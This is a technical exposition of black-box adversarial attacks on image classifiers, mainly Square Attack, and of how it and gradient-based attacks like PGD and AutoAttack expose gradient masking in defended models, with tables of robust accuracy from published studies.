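Most of the image classifiers in these experiments begin with a convolutional layer. Its filters are small grids of weights, for example 3 × 3, that slide across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the results. If an attacker changes one pixel by ε, the output changes by at most ε times the size of that pixel's weight. The attacker therefore has to change every pixel under the filter to change the output as much as possible.

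Suppose the attacker may change 36 pixels. In a 6 × 6 square, a 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside the changed area at 4 × 4 = 16 positions. In a 4 × 9 rectangle it fits at 2 × 7 = 14 positions, in a 3 × 12 rectangle at 10, and in a 2 × 18 rectangle at none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, gives the most positions for a given area.

The proof only concerns an upper bound on changes in the first layer. Reaching that bound would also require the sign of each pixel's change to match the filter's weights, which the attacker does not know. Experiments on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels, also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. A small solid square fits these filters less well, but the attack still caused every image to be misclassified, with an average of 48 to 86 queries.

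A separate reason to use one sign for a whole square and channel is that neighboring pixels often have similar gradients. Suppose the gradient equals 1 at all 49 pixels of a 7 × 7 square. Shifting every pixel by the same amount in the same direction changes the loss by about 49 times that amount. If each pixel's sign is chosen independently at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the average size of the change is about 6 times that amount.

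### The ablation

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each design choice on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. In the table, "scattered pixels" means the attack changed the same number of pixels at random positions.

| Shape of the change | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
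| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing the shape alone reduces the average from 401 queries to 153, changing the signs alone reduces it to 339, and changing both reduces it to 73. The stripes mainly help with easy images, since they cut the median from 26 to 11. On another undefended network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

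Every variant in the table eventually found an adversarial example for every image, so the ablation measures only how quickly each one succeeds against a model that is easy to attack. It does not show which variant would find the most adversarial examples on a robust model.

Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated part of the comparison. On ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 78 queries and failed on none of the images, while NES averaged 1,335 queries and failed on 8.7%. Placing 16 squares in each step instead of one raised Square Attack's average to 194, and two other schedules for halving p gave averages of 74 and 92. The exact schedule seems to matter little, at least on undefended networks.

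### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a random search of this kind converges, under conditions that the attack itself does not fully meet. Let g be the loss, δₜ the change proposed at step t, and γₜ = γ/√T a step size for a search of T steps. The proposals must average to zero and satisfy, for some constants C and C̃ and for every direction v,

E‖δₜ‖² ≤ γₜ²C  and  E|⟨δₜ, v⟩| ≥ C̃γₜ‖v‖

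The first condition keeps the proposals from being too long. The second requires them to have some component along every direction, so that the search cannot overlook one. If g is also smooth, with a constant L that limits how quickly its gradient can change, then

min over t of E‖∇g(xₜ)‖ ≤ 2/(γC̃√T) · ( g(x₀) − E g(x_T₊₁) + γ²CL/2 )

The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a long enough search comes close to a point where the gradient is zero.

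The result covers the variant with an independent sign for every value, which needed 153 queries on average, but not the final attack, which needed 73. This is because effects can cancel within a square that has only one sign. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, like a checkerboard, any 2 × 2 square covers two pixels of each kind, so the attack cannot detect the slope. This problem disappears once the squares have shrunk to single pixels.

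The theorem gives an evaluator little assurance. It assumes that the loss is smooth and that the perturbation can be any size, but a masked model's loss may have many jumps, and every attack here limits the size of the perturbation. A point with zero gradient also need not be an adversarial example. The evidence that Square Attack works on masked models comes from experiments.

### The ℓ2 version

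Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. An attacker who has reached it can change one part of the image more only by changing another part less.

The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore moves its budget between parts of the image. It starts from a 5 × 5 grid of tiles that together use the full budget. At each step it picks two random square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and adds the freed budget to the other. If the squared changes add up to 0.5 in one window and 1.0 in the other, the strengthened window ends up with 1.5. The attack also reuses any budget lost when clipping pixels to the valid range. As in the ℓ∞ version, it keeps the new image only if the margin loss falls.

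The pattern that the ℓ2 Square Attack adds to a window has two peaks of opposite sign. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image with p = 0.1, the first windows are 9 pixels wide. Before rescaling, the pattern's magnitude is 1.46 at each peak, 0.46 one pixel away, 0.21 two pixels away, and less beyond that. Most of the budget therefore goes to a few pixels, as in typical ℓ2 adversarial examples.

### An ℓ∞-trained model attacked in ℓ2

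Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel at once. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under the ℓ2 norm. Earlier work had found that the network's gradients mislead PGD under this norm. Each gradient-free attack had 10,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
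| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, the network's obscurity is at least 66.8 percentage points to a single PGD run and at least 33.6 to 100 restarts. Accuracy under PGD falls by another 15 points between 10 and 100 restarts, so an evaluator who compared the two could have guessed from PGD alone that the search was far from finished. By contrast, on the network that Mądry and colleagues had tested with 100,000 restarts, nearly all runs ended at about the same loss.

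Square Attack's result varied little across random seeds. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the attack at ε = 2.0 with ten seeds on 1,000 images, and the accuracy was 16.0% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

They do not explain why the network masks its gradients in ℓ2, but its training suggests a possible reason. A budget of 2.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each one by only 0.09, which the network has learned to withstand. The same budget can change 17 pixels by 0.6 each. At ε = 2.5, Square Attack broke nearly all the images, whereas the strongest known ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 breaks about 12%, so on most images the ℓ2 attack presumably had to change some pixels by more than 0.3. If the network has learned to ignore small changes, its gradient may be a poor guide to which pixels would matter if they changed a lot.

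### Why the other gradient-free attacks did worse

The abstract of *Square Attack* states that the method does not use local gradient information and "thus is not affected by gradient masking". But SignHunter and SimBA do not use the model's gradient either, and at ε = 2.5 both reduced accuracy less than a single run of PGD did. Avoiding gradients is therefore not enough, because an attack also has to propose changes that can succeed within the perturbation limit.

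*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which tries to find only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The attack starts with a guess for all the signs and moves every pixel by the same amount in the guessed direction. It then flips all the signs at once, then those of the first half of the image, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single pixels, keeping each flip that does not reduce the model's loss.

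This works well under the ℓ∞ norm, where the attack can move every pixel by the full limit. Under the ℓ2 norm, moving all 784 pixels by the same amount limits each change to ε/√784 = ε/28, or 0.09 at ε = 2.5. SignHunter's first pass, which takes about 2,000 queries on MNIST, therefore tests only images well inside the region where the network was trained to be robust. Since the best ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 break only about 12% of images, no choice of signs at 0.09 could have broken many more. Later passes start from the previous result and can move some pixels further, but this evidently did not help much.

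Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly pointed out the weakness themselves. They calculated that an ℓ2 limit of 3 on MNIST lets SignHunter change each pixel by about 0.1, while other attacks can change ten pixels by 0.9 each. SignHunter still did well in their tests on undefended MNIST networks, because changes of 0.1 were enough. An evaluator who tried the attack only on such a network would not have noticed the problem.

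SimBA fails for a different reason. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe a procedure short enough to fit in 20 lines of code. The attack picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as a single pixel, and adds a fixed step. If the probability of the correct class does not fall, it subtracts the step instead, and if that does not help either, it moves on. It never uses the same direction twice, and all the directions are perpendicular, so after T accepted steps of size s the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of

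√T · s

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA on MNIST with a step of 0.5, which they chose by grid search. With an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, SimBA reaches the limit after 25 accepted steps, since √25 × 0.5 = 2.5. It accepts any pixel change that helps at all and cannot undo it later, so it may reach the limit with 25 changes that each help only a little. The ℓ2 Square Attack can move perturbation from one part of the image to another. On ImageNet, SimBA's success rate likewise stopped rising once its perturbations reached the limit, while Square Attack's continued to rise.

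Bandits did better than the other two. Like NES, it estimates a gradient from differences in the loss, but it carries information from one step to the next and can assume that neighboring pixels have similar gradients. It reduced accuracy to 32.4% at ε = 2.5, slightly lower than PGD with 100 restarts, and to 80.1% at ε = 2.0, about the same as a single PGD run. Because Bandits follows an estimated gradient, the same misleading slopes may have affected it, although the experiments do not isolate the cause. Its settings also came from a grid search, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation.

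At ε = 2.0, none of these three attacks reduced overall accuracy further than PGD did, so an evaluator who had checked PGD with any of them could have concluded that the PGD result was sound.

### What logit pairing trains for

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed two cheap alternatives to adversarial training that use no adversarial examples at all. Clean logit pairing takes random pairs of ordinary training images, x and x′, and adds a penalty for the difference between their logits:

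cross-entropy + λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The two images usually belong to different classes, so the penalty works against the classifier's main task. Kannan and colleagues meant it only as a control for a method that takes more computation, which pairs each image with its own adversarial example, and they were surprised that the control seemed to produce robust models. They suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, which stops the model from becoming overconfident. They tested this idea with logit squeezing, which penalizes the size of the logits directly. In both methods, they also added random noise to the training images.

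On MNIST at ε = 0.3, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Random noise alone gave about 25%. PGD ran for 40 steps of 0.01 from one random starting point. The only black-box test was a transfer attack, because the black-box threat model did not allow queries. The evaluation therefore included no gradient-free attack that could have revealed gradient masking.

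### How PGD broke it

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions of these models because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. Their logit squeezing model kept 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under the original PGD settings, compared with the published 86.4%, so the two models were not equivalent.

They plotted the loss around individual images along two random directions. For the logit pairing models on MNIST, the surface had many separate peaks. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops at the top, even if the loss there is too low for a misclassification. They then ran PGD from 10,000 random starting points per image and compared the final losses. On some images, only a small share of the starting points led to an adversarial example.

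This explains how they broke the defenses with PGD itself. They first searched for better settings, and on MNIST they increased the step size from 0.01 to about 0.2, two-thirds of the allowed change, and the number of steps from 40 to 200. These longer steps can jump over a small peak, as Square Attack's long moves do. They then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded.

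Andriushchenko and colleagues later attacked the same models with Square Attack, using one run of up to 20,000 queries. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, clean logit pairing | MNIST, logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | CIFAR-10, logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, original settings | 62.4% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 27.0% |
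| PGD, better settings, 1 run | 29.1% | 39.0% | 0.4% | 7.0% |
| PGD, better settings, many restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| SPSA | 44.8% | 54.1% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% | 0.1% | 13.2% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

"Many restarts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The same 10,000 restarts reduced an adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy to 88.0%, from 95.2% under the original PGD settings. Thousands of PGD restarts do not break every model, so the collapse of the logit pairing models is good evidence that they had little robustness.

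Square Attack would have been a very good check on the original PGD evaluation on MNIST. It lowered accuracy 56 points further than PGD did on the clean logit pairing model and 68 points further on the logit squeezing model. SPSA would also have revealed the problem, with accuracy about 17 points below the PGD result on each model, though Mosbach and colleagues note that it was weaker than their attack with restarts. SignHunter would have missed the problem with clean logit pairing almost entirely, since its result differs from PGD's by only 0.3 points. The ℓ2 limit cannot explain this, because these attacks used the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, Bandits did worse than the original PGD attack on both models.

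Square Attack was weaker than PGD on the CIFAR-10 logit squeezing model, where robust accuracy was 7.2% under Square Attack and 1.7% under PGD with 100 restarts. An evaluator who used only Square Attack would have overestimated that model's robustness by at least 5.5 percentage points. Square Attack was stronger on the MNIST logit squeezing model, where robust accuracy was 2.6%, compared with 5.0% under PGD with 10,000 restarts.

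### What the attacks cost

On MNIST, 10,000 restarts of 200 steps take 2 million gradient steps for an image that no restart breaks, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Square Attack needs at most 20,000 forward passes per image, so it achieved a similar result with at least 100 times less computation. SPSA used 200 steps with a batch size of 8,192, which is at least 1.6 million queries, but failed to break far more images.

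Square Attack compares less favorably if the evaluator tunes PGD first. Even if backward passes took no compute, a budget of 20,000 queries would allow only 100 PGD runs with the better settings. For clean logit pairing on MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues report 29.1% accuracy after one run and 4.1% after 10,000. The accuracy at equal compute lies somewhere between the two, so it could be higher or lower than Square Attack's 6.1%.

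On CIFAR-10, a single well-tuned PGD run of 400 gradient steps reduced the two models' robust accuracy to 0.4% and 7.0%. Square Attack reduced it to 0.2% and 7.2% with up to 20,000 queries. Better PGD settings were enough to produce nearly all of the drop in measured accuracy, so an evaluator who had found them would have gained very little from the gradient-free attack.

However, finding those settings also took computation, since Mosbach and colleagues ran a grid search over step sizes and numbers of steps. An evaluator has to suspect a problem before starting such a search, and the original settings were standard for MNIST. Square Attack used p = 0.3 on all four models and needed no separate search for each defense, so it is useful as a first check that can show that PGD needs more tuning.

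Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran this check on post-averaging, a defense that averages a network's outputs over random points around the image. At ε = 8/255, PGD left it with 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but Square Attack left it with 15.8% and 0.4%. As with NATTACK on randomized defenses, some of Square Attack's successes may be lucky draws, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 70 points.

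### The same MNIST models in ℓ∞

Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked Mądry's network under the ℓ∞ norm that it was trained for, along with a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the model's predictions. Many researchers had already tried to lower the accuracy of these two networks, mostly with white-box attacks and without any limit on computation. The results at ε = 0.3 were close to the best that anyone had achieved:

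| Model | Best previous attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.13% | 88.25% |
| TRADES | 93.33% | 92.58% |

These figures cover 10,000 test images, so Square Attack broke 75 more images than the best previous attack on the TRADES model and 12 fewer on the other model. Andriushchenko and colleagues do not report how many images only Square Attack broke on each model.

The attack needed far more computation here than against logit pairing. It was run 50 times on each image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries for an image it never breaks. The main text of "Square Attack" gives the size of the first squares as p = 0.8 for this experiment, which means 25 pixels wide on a 28-pixel image, but the supplement gives p = 0.3 for all ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, which means 15 pixels. Anyone reproducing the result should probably try both.

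The large budget also complicates the comparison with SignHunter, which left 91.47% accuracy on Mądry's network. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their 88.25% as better "by a large margin", but SignHunter was limited to 5,000 queries per image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that PGD left 89.71% with a moderate budget of 5,000 gradient steps, split into 50 restarts. PGD thus overestimated the accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with at least 33.6 points for 100 restarts on the same kind of network in ℓ2. An evaluator who checked this network for masking only in ℓ∞ would have found little, and could not have relied on that result under another norm.

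## Square Attack inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein made Square Attack one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which uses the same settings on every model. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers and published the accuracy under each attack. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on nine models, eight of them trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, gradient-based attacks nearly always did better, even on several models where PGD with the usual loss had failed badly. A better loss was therefore enough to overcome much of the gradient masking in this collection.

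### The four attacks

Croce and Hein wanted an evaluation that needs no tuning for each new defense. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the length of Square Attack's moves. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

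One version of APGD maximizes cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed, and runs nine times, each time targeting a different wrong class. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth is a single run of Square Attack with at most 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

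Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on a lack of variety in the attacks, because most papers had used only PGD or weaker versions of it. They wanted attacks that fail on different models, and Square Attack was a natural choice because it uses no gradients and has few settings. Each attack in AutoAttack did much worse than the best one on at least one model, but on every model at least one attack worked reasonably well.

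AutoAttack runs Square Attack on a schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stops it halfway through. The first squares cover 80% of the image, and the smallest are 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 25 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. A full run would end with squares about half as wide.

### Where Square Attack was strongest

The table shows how many models had their lowest accuracy under Square Attack out of the four attacks, and how many had lower accuracy under Square Attack than under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is the closest of the four to ordinary PGD.

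| Dataset | Models | Square Attack best of four | Square Attack beats APGD with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 1 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the ninth MNIST model, Square Attack and targeted APGD both reduced accuracy to zero. On the other eight, Square Attack left between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points less accuracy than the best gradient-based attack. The single CIFAR-10 model was a k-winners-take-all network, and there the difference was 11.9 points. These are the results for that network and four others:

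| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jang and colleagues, MNIST | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
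| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

The k-winners-take-all network's accuracy under FAB was 79.28%, the same as without any attack. Croce and Hein then ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, which reduced accuracy to 8.0%. The adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of this type to 0.16%, so AutoAttack's robust accuracy estimate of 18.50% was probably still far too high.

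Part of Square Attack's lead on MNIST came from AutoAttack's limited use of gradient-based attacks, as it runs APGD with the cross-entropy loss only once. Five restarts lowered robust accuracy on Mądry's model from 90.57% to 89.40%, which reduces the lead from 2.0 points to 0.8. On the model from Jang and colleagues, five restarts left robust accuracy at 92.45%, still more than 4 points above Square Attack's result. Square Attack lost much less from its short run, as a single run of 5,000 queries left 88.56% on Mądry's model, while Andriushchenko and colleagues had needed 50 runs of 20,000 queries to reach 88.25%.

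Square Attack was clearly weaker than targeted APGD on ordinary adversarially trained models. It left 7 to 10 points more accuracy on the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and 18 and 19 points more on the two ImageNet models. It also added almost nothing to the combined result. On each of the ten CIFAR-10 models, the full AutoAttack broke between 1 and 24 more images out of 10,000 than targeted APGD alone, and some of those may have been broken by FAB or the cross-entropy version of APGD. This fits the expectation of Carlini and colleagues that very few images should be broken only by a gradient-free attack.

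Square Attack can also fail on a model with no robustness. One defense trains three small networks to disagree with each other and combines their predictions. At ε = 0.02, each of the three gradient-based attacks reduced its accuracy from 93.44% to below 0.2%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 88.55%.

### How large logits hide the gradient

One of the CIFAR-10 models on which Square Attack beat APGD with the cross-entropy came from Atzmon and colleagues, who trained it by controlling the position of its decision boundaries. APGD with the cross-entropy left 79.67% accuracy and Square Attack left 47.99%. This is the model, mentioned at the start, whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. For an image with correct class y, logits z and probabilities p, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

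∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is tiny. In exact arithmetic their size would not matter, because PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But single-precision numbers lose accuracy below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ (roughly e⁻⁸⁷), and numbers not much smaller round to zero. If the correct class leads every other class by 100, each of the other probabilities is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The computer may then store them all as zero and p_y as exactly 1, which makes the whole gradient zero.

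Dividing all the logits by 10 reduces the lead to 10, and e⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00005, which the computer can store. Croce and Hein tried divisors of 10, 100 and 1,000 on this model. But someone has to notice the problem and choose the divisor.

A loss that uses the logits directly avoids the probabilities altogether. PGD with the margin loss left only about 40% accuracy on this model without any rescaling. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle still cause numerical trouble for the margin loss, so they divided it by another difference between logits:

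DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ is the highest logit and z_π₃ the third highest. If the logits are 8, 5 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, does not change the loss. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model's prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong.

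The targeted version, which aims for a wrong class t, needs a different denominator:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would be −1 whenever y was the highest-scoring class and t the third-highest. Its gradient would then be zero, so the attack could not make progress toward t.

### What better gradient-based attacks recovered

Croce and Hein also compared the losses on the 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, running every attack with 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy. The PGD column shows the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

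| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered average accuracy by more than 4 points, while automatic step sizes lowered it by 1 or 2. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

Targeting particular classes also made the attack stronger. On a model trained with sensible adversarial learning, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 48.41% with the ordinary DLR loss and to 35.93% with the targeted one.

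These improvements changed the picture on the seven CIFAR-10 models where Square Attack had beaten APGD with the cross-entropy:

| CIFAR-10 model | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 47.99% | 41.16% |
| Pang and colleagues, new training loss | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| The same loss with adversarial training | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.50% |
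| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 20.44% | 32.34% |

Targeted APGD beat Square Attack on every model except k-winners-take-all, whose output jumps as the image changes, making its gradient unreliable whatever the loss. On adversarial interpolation, PGD overestimated robustness by about 35 points, and replacing its figure with Square Attack's would have corrected less than 5 of them.

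For some of these models, step size mattered as much as the loss. On the bilateral adversarial training model, PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 54.84% with steps of ε/10 and to 35.15% with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein compare PGD with such large steps to an "informed random search". The PGD attack that broke the logit pairing models also used large steps.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes why an attack contributes less as the others improve. An additional attack helps on an image only if every other attack has failed on it, and adding attacks to the set can only reduce the number of such images. The success rate is therefore a submodular function of the set of attacks. Square Attack would thus have contributed more to an evaluation that used only PGD with the cross-entropy loss than it did to AutoAttack.

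### Classifiers that read ballots

Large logits can cause this failure in models without any defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. In their scenario, a compromised printer produces bubbles that look empty but that the counting machine reads as marked. They tested common types of network, not the software of any real machine. In their example, 12% of voters leave a race blank, and an attack that works on only 10% of the altered bubbles reverses a two-point lead.

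The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. On one image, the final logits of a ResNet-20 were 49.2 and −48.6, a difference of 97.8, and the gradient was zero, while on a similar image with a difference of 36.6 the gradient was nonzero. For another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly empty or filled bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 bubbles tested.

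Mahmood and colleagues then ran APGD with cross-entropy loss and with a modified DLR loss. Two classes give no third-highest logit for the DLR denominator, so they kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. The table shows robust accuracy for three networks whose training data also included faint and ambiguous marks.

| Network and loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
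|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, modified DLR | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| CaiT, modified DLR | 100% | 50.0% | 9.2% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the perturbation is effectively unlimited, because the attacker can turn an empty bubble into a completely filled one. Any accuracy above zero in the last column therefore means the attack failed. With the cross-entropy loss, the ResNet-20 also seemed to become more robust as ε grew, from 16.8% to 64.4%. Both patterns are among the symptoms of masking that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018, and both can be detected without a gradient-free attack.

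With two classes, it's possible to be quite sure that arithmetic caused the difference. If the correct class has logit z₁ and the other has z₂, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(z₂ − z₁)), and its gradient is

∇CE = p₂ · ∇(z₂ − z₁)

This is the gradient of the modified DLR loss multiplied by the positive number p₂, so in exact arithmetic the gradients of the two losses have the same direction, and the same sign in every entry, at every image. On CaiT, a transformer network, the two losses give almost the same results. On the ResNet-20, p₂ often rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with the cross-entropy no direction to follow.

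Square Attack could probably have exposed this failure too, but only if it used the logits, because the probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0 for many images.

### The warning flag on RobustBench

For each model, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which may come from another attack. It also flags evaluations in which Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks, a warning that Pintor and colleagues described in 2022.

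Such a rule flags nine of the 49 models if Square Attack has to beat all three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, and 16 if it only has to beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss. The additional seven are the ninth MNIST model and the six CIFAR-10 models on which targeted APGD did at least as well as Square Attack. Whether a model is flagged therefore depends as much on the quality of the gradient-based attacks as on the model.

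The flag would be a good reason to distrust the combined result of 18.50% for k-winners-take-all, but it would be close to a false alarm for one of the flagged MNIST models. That model's designers trained it to be provably robust, and their proof shows that at least 93.32% of test images have no adversarial example within ε. The rule would flag the model because Square Attack reduced accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 94.88%. But AutoAttack's combined result already included Square Attack's correction of most of the gradient-based attacks' error, and at 93.96% it was at most 0.64 points above the true worst-case accuracy.

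The absence of a flag is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues automatically built two sets of attacks by repeatedly adding the attack that broke the most additional images per iteration. They ran these sets on 45 of the top RobustBench defenses and lowered the best known accuracy for 29.

### When Square Attack is the weakest

Researchers who propose a defense often cite Square Attack's weakness as evidence that their gradients are sound. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, do this for A3, a small module near the end of an adversarially trained network. A3 learns a mask over the network's channels and uses it to scale down their activations. During training, a scaled-up copy serves as an example of what the network should avoid. The team made the mask differentiable because k-winners-take-all had failed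 through gradient masking.

They checked for masking in three ways. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as ε grew, and Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks in AutoAttack. They concluded that A3 does not rely on masking. But their other results on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, suggest that PGD has some trouble with the module:

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
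| Adversarial training | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Adversarial training with A3 | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| The same, with A3 switched off after training | 48.87% | 46.72% |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD, but it adds 3.0 under AutoAttack. In the last row, which uses the same trained weights, switching the module on for testing raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD and by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. So at test time the module seems mostly to make PGD less successful, while most of the gain that remains under AutoAttack comes from how it changes training.

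The loss is probably part of the reason. The network with A3 kept 52.33% accuracy under a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack, which usually maximizes a margin loss. That is almost 5 points less than it kept under 100 steps of PGD. The network without A3 kept slightly more accuracy under Carlini–Wagner than under PGD. To their credit, Gonçalves and colleagues report AutoAttack results for every model, and the 3-point gain is plausible. But Square Attack's weakness does not show that PGD measured the model's robustness correctly.

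The sensible adversarial learning model is a clearer example. Square Attack left 61.30% accuracy and APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 56.64%, so by the same reasoning the gradients would look sound. But all four attacks together left 34.22%, so the cross-entropy APGD result was at least 22 points too high. As with the small SPSA attack on kernel machines, comparing averages could not reveal this error, because Square Attack's error was larger.

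### Checking the gradient-based attack directly

The indicators of Pintor and colleagues are computed from the gradient-based attack's own run and would catch some of these failures with much less computation. Finding a zero gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, while Square Attack may use 5,000 forward passes on the same image. On the ballot classifiers, a zero gradient also suggests the fix, which is to rescale the logits or change the loss. On k-winners-take-all, the indicator for a loss that varies erratically near the image would probably also have detected a problem.

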